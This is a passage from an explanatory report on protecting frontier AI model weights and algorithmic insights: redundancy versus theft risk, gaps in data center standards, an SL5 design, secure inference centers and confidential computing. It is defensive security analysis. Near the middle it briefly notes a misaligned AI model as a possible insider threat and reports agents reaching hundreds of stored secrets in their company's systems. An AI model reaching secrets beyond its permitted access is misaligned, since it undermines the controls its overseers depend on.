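| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 2.0% | 5% |
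| Two sites | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| Three sites | 5.9% | 0.01% |
| Ten sites | 18.3% | Practically zero |
| One site and two offline encrypted backups | 2.0% | 0.01% |

The second site adds two percentage points of theft risk and removes 4.75 points of the risk of total loss, so it is worth having if losing the model would be at least 41% as bad as having it stolen. The third site adds nearly two more points of theft risk but removes only about a quarter of a point of loss risk, so it makes sense only if loss is about eight times as bad as theft. Loss is unlikely to be that much worse for a dangerous model, because a developer who loses every copy can train another at great expense but can't undo a theft. For a bank's records, loss could easily be worse than theft. The Gulf customers whose only copy was in Bahrain would have been much better off with a second copy at another site.

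A developer can also replace a destroyed copy from a surviving one. If replacing it takes a week, a developer with two sites loses every copy only if the second site fails within a week of the first, which has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year. Two sites with quick replacement are then about as safe from total loss as three without replacement.

The method in the last row of the table avoids much of the conflict. The developer encrypts two copies, stores them offline in separate places and keeps the key elsewhere. A common precaution is to divide the key into three parts, any two of which can rebuild it. If each part has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing two parts is about 0.03%, and so is the chance that a thief gets two. The thief would also need one of the encrypted copies, so the backups add almost nothing to the risk of theft.

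Keeping the decryption key offline doesn't work for a copy of the weights in use, because a chip must decrypt the weights to answer a question, so the key must be available whenever customers are. Backups preserve the model but do not keep the service running. Running the model at additional sites can keep the service available if one site fails, but it increases the risk of theft.

The table's independence assumption fails when the sites share a control plane. If one percentage point of each site's 5% risk comes from something that would destroy all copies together, such as an intruder deleting them with an administrator's credentials, the chance of losing all three sites is about 1%, eighty times the figure in the table. An offline backup would help a great deal because the control plane cannot reach it.

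Sharing a control plane has the opposite effect on theft, lowering the overall risk. If half of each site's 2% theft risk comes from the control plane, the chance of at least one theft across three sites is 3.9%, compared with 5.9% if the sites' risks were independent. Stealing three identical copies does no more harm than stealing one. A developer who moves from three sites at one provider to one site at each of three equally secure providers is therefore safer from destruction but more exposed to theft. Customers with different data at each site don't face this tradeoff, because a control plane breach harms them much more than a local one.

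Counting sites also leaves out the many copies of the weights that training can produce. Chips in a large cluster fail daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). To avoid starting over, developers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights during training. A run that saves one every hour for 60 days accumulates 1,440 unless someone deletes the old ones, and the last few are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

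### What existing security standards leave out

Many data centers follow well-established security standards, including NIST's catalogs of controls and the international standard ISO 27001. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares several of these with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well for the systems they cover but that their writers did not have this kind of data center in mind. It identifies six gaps:

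- **Internal traffic.** Ordinary defenses inspect data at the boundary. In a training cluster most of the data moves between chips inside, too fast for the usual inspection tools.
- **Management systems.** Each server has a small built-in computer through which administrators can control it remotely. An intruder who captures the systems that manage these computers can take over a whole cluster.
- **Hardware and suppliers.** Chips, network cards and switches all run their own software, and so few companies make them that buyers have little leverage to demand better security.
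- **Checkpoints.** The standards do not adequately cover these portable copies of the model.
- **Detection and response.** Tools that work in an office network may not keep up, and stopping a cluster to investigate is expensive. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a one-day stop costs $4.8 million.
- **Physical security.** Outside classified sites, the standards rarely ask for enough protection against signals leaking from equipment.

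The second gap is a smaller version of the control plane problem. A company that moves out of a public cloud no longer has other tenants to worry about, but it still has central systems that can reach every machine. The Foundation recommends isolating those systems and treating them as the most sensitive network on the site. It prefers adding AI-specific requirements to existing standards, as the SL5 proposal does, over writing new ones.

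### A design for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of requirements for stopping the most capable states. They assume an attack equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their goal is to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The protected network has several layers:

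1. The network has no connection to the internet and no part that the public can reach. It can span several buildings, but every machine and every office on it must be inside a "Red Zone".
2. A Red Zone has unbroken walls, shielding against electronic leaks, and entrances with two interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.
3. The weights stay in a Weight Enclave, a smaller network inside a single building. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature can run there, and programmers cannot work on it interactively.
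4. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Anything too big for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.
5. Connections between buildings on the wider network pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights' size. A thief using all of a one-megabit-per-second connection would need 185 days to copy out two terabytes of weights. The thief would need about 50 years if they used only 1% of the connection to avoid notice. The same connection could carry about 30 answers of 4,000 characters every second, which is plenty for a research team.

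A limit on outgoing data would not be enough to protect the weights of a popular product. A billion answers a day, at 4 kilobytes each, come to four terabytes, twice the size of the weights, so a limit that let them through would also let the weights out in half a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send out. Dividing the service among a hundred sites would lower each site's limit and stretch the theft from any one site to 50 days, but the developer would then have a hundred sites to guard. Limits on volume also do little against rivals who train an imitation on the answers, a practice Martindale (2026) describes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

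Thiergart and colleagues' draft leaves substantial questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data before it reaches a model. If encrypted links between distant sites turn out to be insecure, training one model across several data centers might become impractical.

They also classify a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, though this draft includes no defenses specific to one. The concern is practical because OpenAI's agents reached hundreds of stored secrets in the company's own systems during the Hugging Face episode, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

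### Answering questions from inside a vault

In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under SL5. RAND answers in *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) that it can, for a limited set of users. RAND proposes data centers used only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The proposal combines three methods.

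Strict partitioning divides the system into separate parts so that an intruder who captures one does not automatically control the rest. A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A simple version is an optical fiber with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no software flaw can make it run backward. Since a useful model must both receive questions and send answers, a site hosting one presumably needs a diode for each direction. The outgoing link remains a possible route for theft, so its speed and contents matter.

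The third method is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the rules for passing messages between the parts meet their specification. Such a proof can rule out, for example, a badly formed request that makes the receiving machine run the sender's code, but it can't rule out a mistake in the specification itself. RAND wants each component to have as few features as possible because small designs are easier to specify and prove correct.

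RAND thinks operators could build such centers now with proven technology, but recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. It recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted access to the building make them unsuitable for most customers. A developer who updates a model every few weeks and lets it browse the web for users could not work this way.

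### What a shared cloud can supply

The most useful protection that a general cloud can offer is confidential computing, which lets a developer run a model on a provider's machines without trusting the provider's staff. The basic procedure is:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor.
2. The processor measures the software that is about to run and signs the result with a key it holds.
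3. The developer checks the signature and confirms that the software is the approved version.
4. Only then does the developer release the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The processor decrypts them inside protected memory that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how confidential computing can protect users' data as well as the model. RAND's 2024 report recommends it for security levels 4 and 5, according to Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists versions from Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS.

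The protection that confidential computing offers depends on the chip. Jang reports that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, lack it, and Anthropic uses Google's cloud as well as others. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection relies on the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and manufacturers don't promise resistance to physical tampering. Confidential computing is therefore better at stopping a corrupt administrator or a hacked hypervisor than a state agent with access to the building. Guo and Tomlinson warn that tenants who share hardware face breakout attacks, in which one customer escapes its virtual machine and reaches another's data.

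| Protection | Can a general shared cloud supply it? |
|---|---|
| Fast patching and constant monitoring | Yes, usually better than a developer could alone |
| Encrypted storage and strict access to checkpoints | Yes, if the developer uses them |
| Confidential computing | Yes on some chips, mainly against software attacks |
| Machines reserved for one customer | Yes, at extra cost |
| Separate management systems | Only partly, because tenants share the control plane |
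| A hardware limit on outgoing data | Only in a cluster built for it |
| No internet connection, shielded rooms and cleared staff | No, these need a dedicated site |

Below about SL3 or SL4, a large provider's security team probably serves most developers better than their own would. Above that level, a general cloud's main advantages, such as letting anyone connect from anywhere and moving customers among shared machines, become weaknesses.

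However, a cloud company could own the dedicated site instead of the developer. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate classified data centers for the US government, and a cloud company with that experience may be the best builder of an SL5 site. The site would be centrally owned but would operate in isolation. The developer would gain the provider's expertise but not instant updates, because outside software would have to be inspected before entering. A developer could also keep its most capable model in a dedicated site for research and serve the public a weaker one from ordinary clouds, so that a thief who stole one of the many public copies would get only the weaker model.

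### Ideas are harder to lock up than weights

A developer's valuable secrets also include algorithmic insights, which are techniques that make models cheaper or better and can fit in a few lines of code. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to these insights in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They report that from 2012 to 2023, improved techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen insight can therefore save a rival a lot of time and money, though the rival still needs chips and data to use it.

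Weights can be stored on a few guarded servers, but insights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put it, "resist centralization". They exist in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads, and can leak through a conference talk or a glance at a screen. The study lists 44 ways to steal them. Its experts rated attacks through people and careless procedures as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for months would not stop an employee from describing a new training method to an outsider.

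The choice of host therefore matters much less for insights than for weights. A good provider can protect the servers that hold the code, but not what the staff know or discuss. The main defense is compartmentalization, which means telling people only what their work requires. At the highest security levels, it could include isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these measures to interfere with work more than equivalent protection for weights would, because research depends on exchanging ideas.

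A developer might protect its weights more strongly than its insights, for example with weights at SL4 and insights at the equivalent of SL2, if it thinks attackers mainly want the weights. But weights also reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so a developer who wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights as well.
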